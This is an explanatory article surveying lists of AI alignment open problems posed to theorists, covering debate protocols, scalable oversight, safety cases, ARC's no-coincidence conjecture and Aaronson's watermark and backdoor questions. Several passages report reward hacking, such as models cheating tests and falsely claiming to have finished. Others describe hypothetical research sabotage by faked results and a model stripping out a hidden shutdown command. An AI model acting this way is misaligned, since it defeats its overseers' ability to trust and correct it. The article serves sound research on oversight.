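# Open-problem lists that pose AI alignment as questions for theorists

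## What these lists are and the theory they draw on

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check what it does. Since 2023, government institutes, nonprofits and workshops have published lists of alignment problems for complexity theorists, learning theorists, game theorists and economic theorists. The compilers try to turn worries about AI into questions that a proof could settle.

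One such question comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. If an AI system gives a judge an argument with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only a hundred, when can the judge trust the conclusion? In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of its agenda for complexity theorists, AISI turns this question into a request for better rules for a weak but trusted judge to use in supervising much more powerful AI systems.

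Spot checks work only for some arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with an example from social science. A claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and an AI system says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the system has misreported at least a quarter of the papers it lists as support. A judge who checks one of the listed papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and checking sixteen will expose it about 99 times in 100. If the system instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn the majority, so the judge has to check all fifty.

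A single false step often invalidates a long chain of reasoning. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a hundred steps at random has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. The judge could ask a second AI system to point to the flaw, but that system may not know where it is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), written after experiments with human debaters, describes arguments that both sides know to be wrong although neither can locate the error. Alignment researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The paper's toy example uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest opponent can prove that factors exist, so at least one of the two statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one would be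 able to factor the number.

A theorist could answer AISI's question by designing a protocol, meaning fixed rules for the exchange between the AI systems and the judge, and proving that it is complete and sound. A protocol is complete if an honest party can get the judge to accept a true claim, and sound if a dishonest party can only rarely get the judge to accept a false one. The proof also has to bound how many steps the judge checks and how much computing the honest party needs. A proof that no such protocol exists would also answer the question.

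### The alignment problem and scalable oversight

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour through reward. A person or a program scores what the system produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But a system can score well without doing what its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. Reward hacking gets worse as tasks get harder. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report that on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both were frontier models when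 the paper appeared in May 2026.

Many definitions of alignment mention an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. According to the Singapore document, scientists still cannot say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most research aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This focus suits theorists, who can treat behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs.

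Even behaviour is hard to supervise when nobody can reliably tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks cause no difficulty. People can tell whether a picture has a bus in it, for example, without being able to define a bus. Problems arise when human judgment errs systematically, as it might when deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of the next model. Training on human approval then rewards work that looks right, and the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Scientists usually correct bad judgments by trying again, as physicists did when they gave up the luminiferous aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity. But a mistake about a sufficiently capable AI system might not come to light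 until the system is deployed, when there may be no chance to try again.

Scalable oversight covers methods for judging and rewarding AI work that is too hard for people to judge directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed "scalable supervision" for cases where the true objective is too expensive to evaluate often. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from expense to ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) cites a definition from that year about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The same paper found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. AISI's questions for complexity theorists centre on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a limited judge.

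### What a weak judge can check

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be asked of any input of a given kind, such as "is this number prime?" for whole numbers. Theorists identify the problem with the set L of inputs whose answer is yes, and ask how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is polynomial because it takes about n² steps, but trying every setting of an n-digit lock is not, because 10ⁿ eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

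P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. For a problem in NP, every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a timetable can prove that a set of exams fits into five days without clashes. For a problem in coNP, every no answer has such a proof. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses a coNP question close to alignment: does a given neural network avoid bad outputs on every possible input? A single bad input proves that the answer is no, but a yes answer may have no short proof.

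*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) matches these classes to what a human supervisor can do. Tasks that people can demonstrate themselves correspond to P. Tasks that people cannot demonstrate, but whose results they can judge, correspond to NP. For example, people cannot make a robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, but they can recognize a backflip. For still harder tasks, people cannot judge the results without help.

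PSPACE is a much larger class, made up of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether there are more than k primes below 2ⁿ. A machine can check the exponentially many candidates one at a time and store only the running count.

In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier questions an all-powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so that a prover defending a false claim will almost certainly contradict itself. The 1990 theorem IP = PSPACE established that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave the example of a superintelligent alien who claims that White can force a win at chess. The alien could prove this to a human through a short conversation that required only small computations from the human, and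 could not do so if the claim were false. The related PCP theorem established that a prover can rewrite any proof for a problem in NP so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching an error.

An oracle is a black box that answers any question in one step without showing how. Each question is called a query, and theorists count queries the way they count steps. In alignment work, the oracle usually stands for a person. A human-judgment oracle takes a question u, written as a string of bits, and returns a verdict O(u) of 0 or 1. Asking a lawyer about every clause of a 10,000-clause contract takes 10,000 queries. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use legal drafting as their motivating example and look for protocols whose number of queries does not grow with the length of the contract.

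### Learning and games

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard account of when a learner can trust what it has learned from examples. The learner sees examples drawn at random from some source and must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right on new examples from the same source. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is perfect. A learner that wants at most 1% error, with 99% confidence, needs (ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) / 0.01 examples, or about 1,850, and can then adopt any rule that fits them all. Companies release models into situations unlike their tests, and PAC theory has little to offer there because it assumes that all examples come from the same source. AISI's *Learning Theory* accordingly treats much of alignment as a learning failure, in which a model does well on its training objective but then acts unsafely because the inputs shifted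 or the reward was wrong.

Regret measures how much worse a learner that acts repeatedly does over time than the best policy in some comparison set. If a commuter tries two routes over 1,000 days and arrives on time on 850 of them, but would have arrived on time on 900 by always taking the better route, the commuter's regret is 50. A good learning algorithm makes the average regret per day shrink towards zero.

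Developers train debating systems to win and hope that winning requires honesty. Game theory is relevant because whether winning requires honesty depends on the game's equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, as when everyone drives on the right. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. For example, if the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first and a follower replies, as when a tax office announces its audit rate and taxpayers then decide what to declare. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering system to be right on almost all questions. Li and colleagues expect training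 to be much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than when it is only the follower's reply in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The lists draw on principal-agent theory from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more and may want something else. For example, a homeowner who cannot see inside the walls has to pay the builder based on what an inspection reveals. In alignment, the human is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the reward serves as the contract. AISI also asks whether debate would have different equilibria if theorists modelled the debaters' limited rationality as something other than limited computing power.

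### Why alignment attracted theorists, and why it put them off

In alignment, a weak party has to check a strong one that it does not trust, a problem complexity theorists and cryptographers have studied for decades. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, as he recalled on AXRP, its case relied heavily on theorems like IP = PSPACE, with a human as the verifier and an AI as the prover. Part of the appeal is that such theorems hold against any prover, however clever. Aaronson describes progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", and the fear is that methods that merely happen to work will stop working against a superintelligence.

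Aaronson never got the idea to work as more than an analogy. The proof of IP = PSPACE reinterprets the AND, OR and NOT gates of a logical formula as arithmetic on polynomials, whose error-correcting properties then expose a cheating prover. This requires a formula, which exists for "White wins" but not for "this AI loves humanity". "Honest" and "human values" were no better defined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking Aaronson for a complexity-theoretic definition of goodness, but he never had any progress to report. He later guessed that stating such a thing mathematically might be "90% of the problem".

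Treating the human judge as an oracle avoids part of this problem, because a theorem about a black box holds whatever the judge's values are. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false once the computation may consult a black box, so they make two provers compete instead. Any mistakes the judge makes also carry over to a protocol built this way.

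A more ordinary deterrent was that researchers need problems that are tractable as well as important. In his May 2023 slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson wrote that science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory to tell you when you are wrong, and that until very recently alignment had neither.

### Open problems and engineering goals

Earlier lists were written for different readers. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, Olah (2016) called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for practical engineering approaches. The paper's five problems were avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable supervision, safe exploration and coping with a change in the kind of input. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into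 small simulated worlds that could serve as a test suite for learning agents.

These were engineering goals. Progress on them is a matter of degree, such as an agent causing fewer side effects than its predecessor, and a result on this year's systems may not carry over to next year's. A theorist's open problem is a true-or-false statement whose terms are defined beforehand, so someone with no interest in AI could settle it and everyone would recognise the answer. AISI's page for complexity theorists has both kinds. "Are there good protocols for training a prover?" is a goal, at least until someone defines "good". AISI also poses an open problem in the theorist's sense. It notes that one existence proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm, conjectures that this is unavoidable, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

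The question about the million-step argument can also take this form. Let L be a decision problem whose yes answers have proofs that a person could check with polynomially many queries to the oracle O. Are there polynomial-time debaters A and B, and a judge V who makes only a constant number of queries, with the following two properties?

- If x is in L and A is honest, V accepts with probability at least 2/3, whatever B does.
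- If x is not in L and B is honest, V accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever A does.

Changing a single term, for instance by giving the honest debaters unlimited computing power, makes a different problem, possibly with a different answer.

Since 2023 theorists have solved some questions of this sort, reframed others and left many unanswered. A solution may be a proof, a lower bound or an impossibility result. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if the debaters are all-powerful, a judge need read only log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with s logic gates. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. Theorists reframe a question when they find it wrongly posed and replace it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier work had analysed the debating game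 and largely ignored the training it was for. Once they stated the learning problem precisely, they found cases in which an adversarial debate is not the best way to use the judge. The lack of an answer is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the question may be deep, badly worded or unread, and theorists seldom publish failed attempts.

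## Who published the lists and how the problems were chosen

UK AISI found many of its questions by trying to write a safety case for debate and noting where the argument had gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* named "problem books and grants" as the institute's way of steering outside research. A day later, the institute explained in another post how its alignment team would choose the problems.

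The team complained that alignment researchers cannot easily tell which problems matter most, because the value of one result depends on what everyone else is doing. Researchers therefore drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on. A safety case sets out everything that must be true for a method to work, so any claim without evidence shows where research is missing. The team expected many of these gaps to turn into well-defined problems in existing fields, and it planned to fund specialists in those fields who had never worked on alignment.

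The team narrowed the search in two ways. It concentrated on arguments that a system is honest, partly because people could use an honest system for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. It also wanted asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough data, computing power and human effort. The team thought that experiments on current models might provide too little evidence about later ones, and that full formal verification might be too hard.

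### From a blank box to a listed question

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined a company that uses an AI agent for its own AI research and has to show that the agent is not sabotaging the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

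1. Training has taught the system to play the debating game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The paper presents its argument as a diagram whose branches end in boxes for evidence. It leaves two boxes blank, including one under the claim that good play produces correct answers.

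Since the company cannot check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of argument. M would take far too much computation to run. A debate follows a single path through the same tree of arguments, and the hope is that good debaters will still arrive at M's answer. But training never makes the debaters perfect, so at best they reproduce a slightly distorted version of M. The argument therefore only works if M is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when a few of its sub-claims are slightly wrong. For example, "two thirds of the papers support this" is a stable conclusion, but "50 papers out of 99 support this" is not. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that M would be stable on real research questions,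 so they left the box empty.

The gap threatens usefulness more than safety. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one system breaks its answer into sub-claims and the other assigns them probabilities. The protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable, so if most interesting questions are unstable, nobody will want to use it.

The paper ends with a list of open problems, which includes a suggestion to transform an unstable computation into a stable one. AISI's May list has this as a question for theorists. Computer scientists already have "threshold theorems" for doing this in some settings, and the team wanted similar theorems for arguments in ordinary language. AISI published its questions for complexity theorists that summer, adding error correction as an example and mentioning that the protocol relies on several independent pieces of evidence.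 The question was the same: "Can we develop related theorems for the natural language context?" AISI left the hardest part, deciding what such a theorem should state, to whoever took up the problem.

Several other questions arise from the same gap. UK AISI asks complexity theorists whether its current definition of stability is right and how to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, written for experimenters, asks how much small changes disrupt oversight protocols in practice.

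A different gap became precise more quickly. The safety case needs human judges who are not systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the judges as an oracle H that returns probabilities instead of a yes or no, and the debate as a machine M that may consult H. The goal is to show that M(H) is safe even when H has systematic errors. In reply to a comment on the May agenda, the team proposed assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on a fraction of that size could change the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. This assumption is precise enough for theorists to work with, but it is still a large one to make about people.

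Questions found this way are only as relevant as the method behind them. The commenter did not expect debate to work, but thought the subproblems would be useful anyway. Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only settings where serious harm would take many bad actions, and they doubt this will be true of the most dangerous systems.

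### ARC's conjectures

ARC, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. It assumes that when a network behaves in a very surprising way, there is a reason that someone could write down and check. ARC stated this assumption formally as the computational no-coincidence conjecture and published it for others to prove or refute.

Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that such networks may usually behave as they do for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason", but he likes the question because it has an answer. In May 2025, AISI invited theorists to settle the conjecture. By the summer the wording had become "prove", although a refutation would be at least as useful to anyone deciding whether to join ARC's programme.

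### Surveys

Surveys start from the literature. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues sorted the field into 18 challenges and posed more than 200 research questions. Hammond and colleagues (2025) surveyed the risks, such as collusion, that arise when many advanced AI systems interact. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* refers economists to that survey for a broader list of problems than its own.

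*The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* surveys the agendas themselves. Its author collected them, named the open problems and tabulated the evidence from each agenda on each problem. Naming the problems took the most time because the author had to work out how the disagreements behind them were related.

Anthropic compiled *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe the problems they thought important and then grouping the answers. The post is for AI researchers who want to know what work they can do today to help developers later, so it has less to offer a complexity theorist.

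A survey covers more topics than a safety case, but a gap it finds in the literature may not weaken any argument that someone needs to make.

### One researcher's questions

Other lists cover gaps in a single researcher's theory. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* says it will end with open problems for anyone who wants to contribute. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents, includes numbered research directions. AISI took several of its questions from her work. One is whether her "infra-Bayesian clone law" could detect when two parts of a model start to treat each other as agents with private goals. An outsider would need to learn much of Kosoy's framework before working on that question.

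Aaronson's questions need less preparation. He says he has no systematic account of where theory can help with alignment, only a collection of problems on which it has helped or plausibly could. He presented one version of the collection at Oxford in May 2024 (University of Oxford, *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, 2024) and another at AISI's workshop in October 2025.

Aaronson's best-known problem concerns watermarks. A language model normally picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. While at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed replacing some of this randomness with the output of a secret function that looks random. The text is as good as before, but anyone with the key can recognise its source. However, a student can remove the mark by asking for an essay in French and translating it by machine. Aaronson therefore asks whether a watermark could attach to the ideas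 in a text instead of the words, and how to define this formally. Some of his colleagues in alignment object that catching cheats has little to do with stopping a superintelligence. He replies that the general question is whether one can "stamp" an AI system so that its outputs are always recognisable.

Another problem is about a shutdown command that a developer might hide in a model so well that the model could not find it. The model could still wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown, or train a successor without the command. Aaronson asks for a definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by losing abilities that are useful to it.

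He learned of a third problem from Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC. Seeing how a model was trained might help people understand it, and the problem is whether a short digest of the training would help as much. In the formal version, an efficient function f maps an input x of n² bits, which stands for the training data and random choices, to an output f(x) of n bits, which stands for the trained model. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only with access to x. The question is whether there is always a digest g(x), easy to compute and only about as long as f(x), that makes the same properties easy to compute.

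Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample that comes from cryptography and does not involve AI. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder of bˣ on division by N, for a suitable base b. Anyone who knows x can easily compute the remainder of cˣ on division by N for another base c. A short digest of x, its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), would also be enough. But it is unclear how to compute this digest, or any other that works, without factoring N.

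Aaronson would also like theorems that explain why models often do well on inputs unlike their training data, perhaps based on sparsity. He is still looking for problems, and has asked alignment researchers to treat his group at Texas as a "theory consulting shop".

### The Alignment Project agenda

AISI attached its questions to a funding call, the Alignment Project, which opened for applications on 30 July 2025. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the project needed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Irving (2025) likewise wrote that the project aimed to get more theorists working on safety, including newcomers, in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a thread on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean. When someone asked him about the choice of complexity theory, he replied with links to the agenda.

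UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven fields. Five are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The others are reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training methods, and AI control, which limits the harm a misaligned system can do. AISI advises readers to go straight to their own field.

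Each field's page is divided into problem areas, and each area has a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters, some subproblems and suggested reading. The summary for the area on independent evidence, for example, describes an AI system that supports a claim with many findings that all come from one source. AISI then explains that a judge could become overconfident, poses five questions and recommends two papers. Some questions come from outside the safety case. AISI credits one set, on judging systems more capable than the people who train them, to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

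For learning theorists, AISI separates 32 "established subproblems" from 27 questions on which it knew of no prior work. It makes the same distinction in much of the reinforcement learning page, but not for economists or cryptographers. The distinction helps newcomers see where they can build on existing work, but it is not always reliable. One question listed as having no known prior work is about regret when a learner can fall into "traps" from which it cannot recover, yet AISI cites Kosoy's 2023 agenda for the idea.

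AISI acknowledged weaknesses in its lists. In May it wrote that many of the problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet". In the summer, The Alignment Project told readers of the forum LessWrong that "lots of the alignment questions focus on scalable oversight / debate". It said this was because of what AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on so far, and promised to cover other areas in the same detail. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, on the project's own website, gives the same explanation but leaves out debate. On the complexity page, debate protocols have ten subproblems and the area for entirely new approaches has none.

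### Enough problems for ten times as many theorists?

AISI claimed in May 2025 that existing problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, and that most of these problems could be tackled separately. It did not say how many theorists were already working on alignment. Its own list had only seven theoretical problems, but the claim also covered questions from ARC and from Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme.

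The summer agenda makes the claim more believable. The pages for complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists and cryptographers contain a total of 117 numbered questions. At least five are repeats, mostly about backdoors, which leaves about 112 distinct questions.

Only about five of the 34 questions for complexity theorists are ready to work on, in that they start from a stated theorem or conjecture and make it reasonably clear what would count as an answer. Two come from ARC. The other three are about improving results on prover-estimator debate, such as by finding a tighter bound on the size of the estimator. Nine of the ten debate questions refer to this protocol, so a better protocol could make several of them obsolete.

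Solving most of the rest means proposing a definition, designing a new protocol or judging which assumptions are realistic. This is proper work for theorists, and there is plenty of it, but it requires a good understanding of alignment, which AISI had hoped newcomers could do without. The tenfold claim is plausible for theorists willing to help formulate the problems, but the list is much too short for those who want a fully formulated problem to solve.

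| Publisher | Date | Audience | Questions | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | Researchers on language models | More than 200, across 18 challenges | None |
| ARC | 2024–2025 | Complexity and learning theorists | Formal conjectures, two of which AISI also lists | Visiting research posts |
| Hammond and colleagues | 2025 | Researchers on multi-agent AI | A taxonomy of risks with open problems | None |
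| AISI alignment team | May 2025 | Theorists, machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists | 7 theoretical, 7 empirical | AISI grants |
| AISI, Alignment Project | July 2025 | Specialists in eleven fields | 34 on complexity, 59 on learning, 14 on economics, 10 on information theory and cryptography, plus those for other fields | Over £27 million in the first round |
| Aaronson | October 2025 | Theoretical computer scientists | Six or so, from loose to fully formal | Three-year grant to his group |

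### New problem statements in 2026

AISI had promised future versions of its agenda, but by August 2026 UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year. Irving has launched a separate alignment research organisation, first called Sequent and now called Resolution. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets priorities for AI safety research as a whole.

The most relevant new questions for theorists come from a paper about handing alignment research to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues ask how to predict a system's behaviour on fuzzy tasks when nobody can score the results, and how to improve the scoring. They warn that existing oversight protocols, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. AISI had put the independence of evidence on its list a year earlier, mainly to support proofs about debate. Bowkis and colleagues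 give the more practical reason that AI systems with shared weights, data and training methods may make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies by such systems could be worth much less than a hundred by different people.

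## What makes a problem statement acceptable to theorists

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) computational no-coincidence conjecture began as a belief that nobody could have proved or refuted. ARC turned it into a mathematical statement in 2023, after discarding several versions. Eric Neyman published it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. The discarded versions and the objections to the published one are a good guide to what theorists want from a problem.

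In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are so sure of things they cannot prove. Most of them believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, yet when he wrote, nobody could even rule out that the digits eventually become all 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that a bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would have shown up in the first million digits. The first claim relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

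Some famous mathematical coincidences have an explanation. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number because it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of tiny terms. But the principle that such coincidences have explanations fails for contrived statements. For example, someone could list the positions of the first thousand 7s in π and then present it as a coincidence that the digit at every listed position is a 7. Gowers therefore applies the principle only to "natural" statements, and he describes naturalness as a matter of degree.

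### The formal statement

A complexity theorist cannot work with "reason" or "natural" until someone defines them. ARC solved this by considering only circuits, which are networks of logic gates. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) had already proposed circuits as a setting for studying heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Such a circuit C, with 3n bits going in and 3n bits coming out, simply shuffles the strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

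- whenever P(C) is true, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice exists.

The advice plays the part of the reason, and P(C) is the outrageous coincidence. To see why it is outrageous, suppose that C shuffles the strings completely at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

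(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 3, the circuit has 9 bits, and 64 inputs end in three zeros. Each has a one in eight chance of a matching output, so the expected number of matches is eight. The chance of no matches is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 5,000. For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs and 1,024 expected matches, and the chance of no matches is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

The statement uses 3n bits because 2n would be too few. With 2n bits, only 2ⁿ inputs would be relevant, so a random shuffle would have one match on average, and about 37% of shuffles would have none.

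A property with odds of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ can still occur by chance if there are enough circuits. In ARC's example distribution, a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 10 that makes more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits, so many of them should have the property by chance. But 2ⁿ soon outgrows any power of n. At n = 17 the odds are about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁹⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁴²⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so one would expect none to have the property by chance. Circuits with the property still exist at that size, such as the one that flips every bit. The reason is obvious in that case, because the circuit turns the n zeros into n ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a reason that someone could write down briefly.

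### The versions that failed

ARC first tried the idea on triangles in random graphs, as one of its researchers explained in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Take three groups of n points and join each pair of points from different groups with a probability of about 1/√n. The graph will have around n^1.5 triangles, give or take n^0.75. A graph with many more than n^1.75 triangles would be an outrageous coincidence, and short advice is always enough for a verifier to recognize such a graph without having time to count its triangles. The principle was therefore true in this setting, but for an uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to a quantity called the permanent, and ARC concluded that it needed a richer setting.

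The first version with circuits used ordinary circuits that take n bits and return one bit. The coincidence was that the circuit returns 1 on every input. This version failed for two reasons. Under some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits, most deep circuits return the same answer whatever the input, so the property is not surprising. The problem also had a trivial solution: a verifier could run the circuit on a hundred random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any advice.

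In the second version, the circuit took 2n bits and returned n, and the coincidence was that it never returned all zeros. This dealt with the trivial solution, because a verifier would have to try about 2ⁿ inputs, on average, to get all zeros from a typical function. But random circuits still tended to collapse to a constant. Reversible circuits can't, because they never send two inputs to the same output.

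### Why 99% and not 100%

Suppose V made no mistakes and rejected every circuit without property P, whatever the advice. Then every circuit with P would have a short proof that it has P. Checking P is in coNP, like checking that a neural network never gives a bad output, and is as hard as any problem in coNP. The stronger conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and ARC's researchers believe is false.

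The hardness claim depends on a construction that ARC gives in a footnote. For any circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, there is a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, any x with C(x) = 1 leaves those zeros in place, which makes P(C′) false. If no such x exists, C′ always turns the zeros into ones, and P(C′) is true. P(C′) is therefore true exactly when C is *unsatisfiable* (no input makes it return 1). The footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable". That version would show that P is NP-hard, but the link to NP = coNP requires P to be coNP-hard.

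The 1% allowance makes V's task much easier, because V only has to establish that C has some structure that could make P(C) true, not that P(C) is true. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. By the calculation above, it has about a 37% chance of satisfying P. Some of these circuits satisfy P with no further explanation, so V has to accept "the first n bits are untouched" as a sufficient reason. V will then also accept many similar circuits that do not satisfy P, which is allowed because such circuits are rare overall.

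This is also how ARC avoids a difficulty in Gowers's principle. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) takes a good reason to require a reasonably short proof. If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, many true statements have no proof short enough to qualify. Then either mathematicians somehow come across only truths that have reasonably short proofs, or a good reason can exist without one. ARC takes the second view and uses V to make it precise.

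### How readers responded

One commenter noticed that the 99% must refer to circuits for which P is false, not to all random circuits, since V has to accept every circuit that satisfies P. ARC replied that the two readings are equivalent if almost no random circuit satisfies P, and that it would abandon the conjecture if that assumption turned out to be wrong. Another commenter showed that if exactly 1% of random circuits satisfied P, V would have to accept those and reject all the rest, which would leave it no room for error.

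The choice of gates matters too. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1. A circuit made entirely of these gates maps the all-zeros input to itself, so it never satisfies P, and a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's example distribution avoids this by allowing every reversible three-bit gate.

One reader argued that nobody could ever refute the conjecture, because a counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits that satisfy P without short advice, but any proof that they all satisfy P would be finite and could serve as the advice. Neyman answered that this only rules out a counterexample that someone can exhibit. A refutation might show that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

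Another reader argued that the principle had to be false. Mathematics contains patterns that hold for a very long time before breaking and statements whose proofs are astronomically long, and some statements should have both properties. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that it expects a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely given the number of places where it could have occurred. The reader still thought that any system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots like those Gödel found in systems of proof. Neither side had a decisive argument. The objection is stronger against Gowers's principle, which covers all of mathematics, than against a statement about finite circuits that allows for error.

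The longest response was *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which proves that, given one more assumption, the 99% can be raised to any figure short of 100%. The proof, stated for circuits that do not satisfy P, tests each circuit twice. If V accepts a circuit C that does not satisfy P, call C a mistake. An input that violates P, together with the advice that led V to accept C, is a short proof that C is a mistake. Since finding a violation of P is NP-complete, C can be efficiently turned into another circuit, f(C), that violates P exactly when C is a mistake. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). Circuits that satisfy P pass both tests, but a mistake passes only if V also wrongly accepts f(C).

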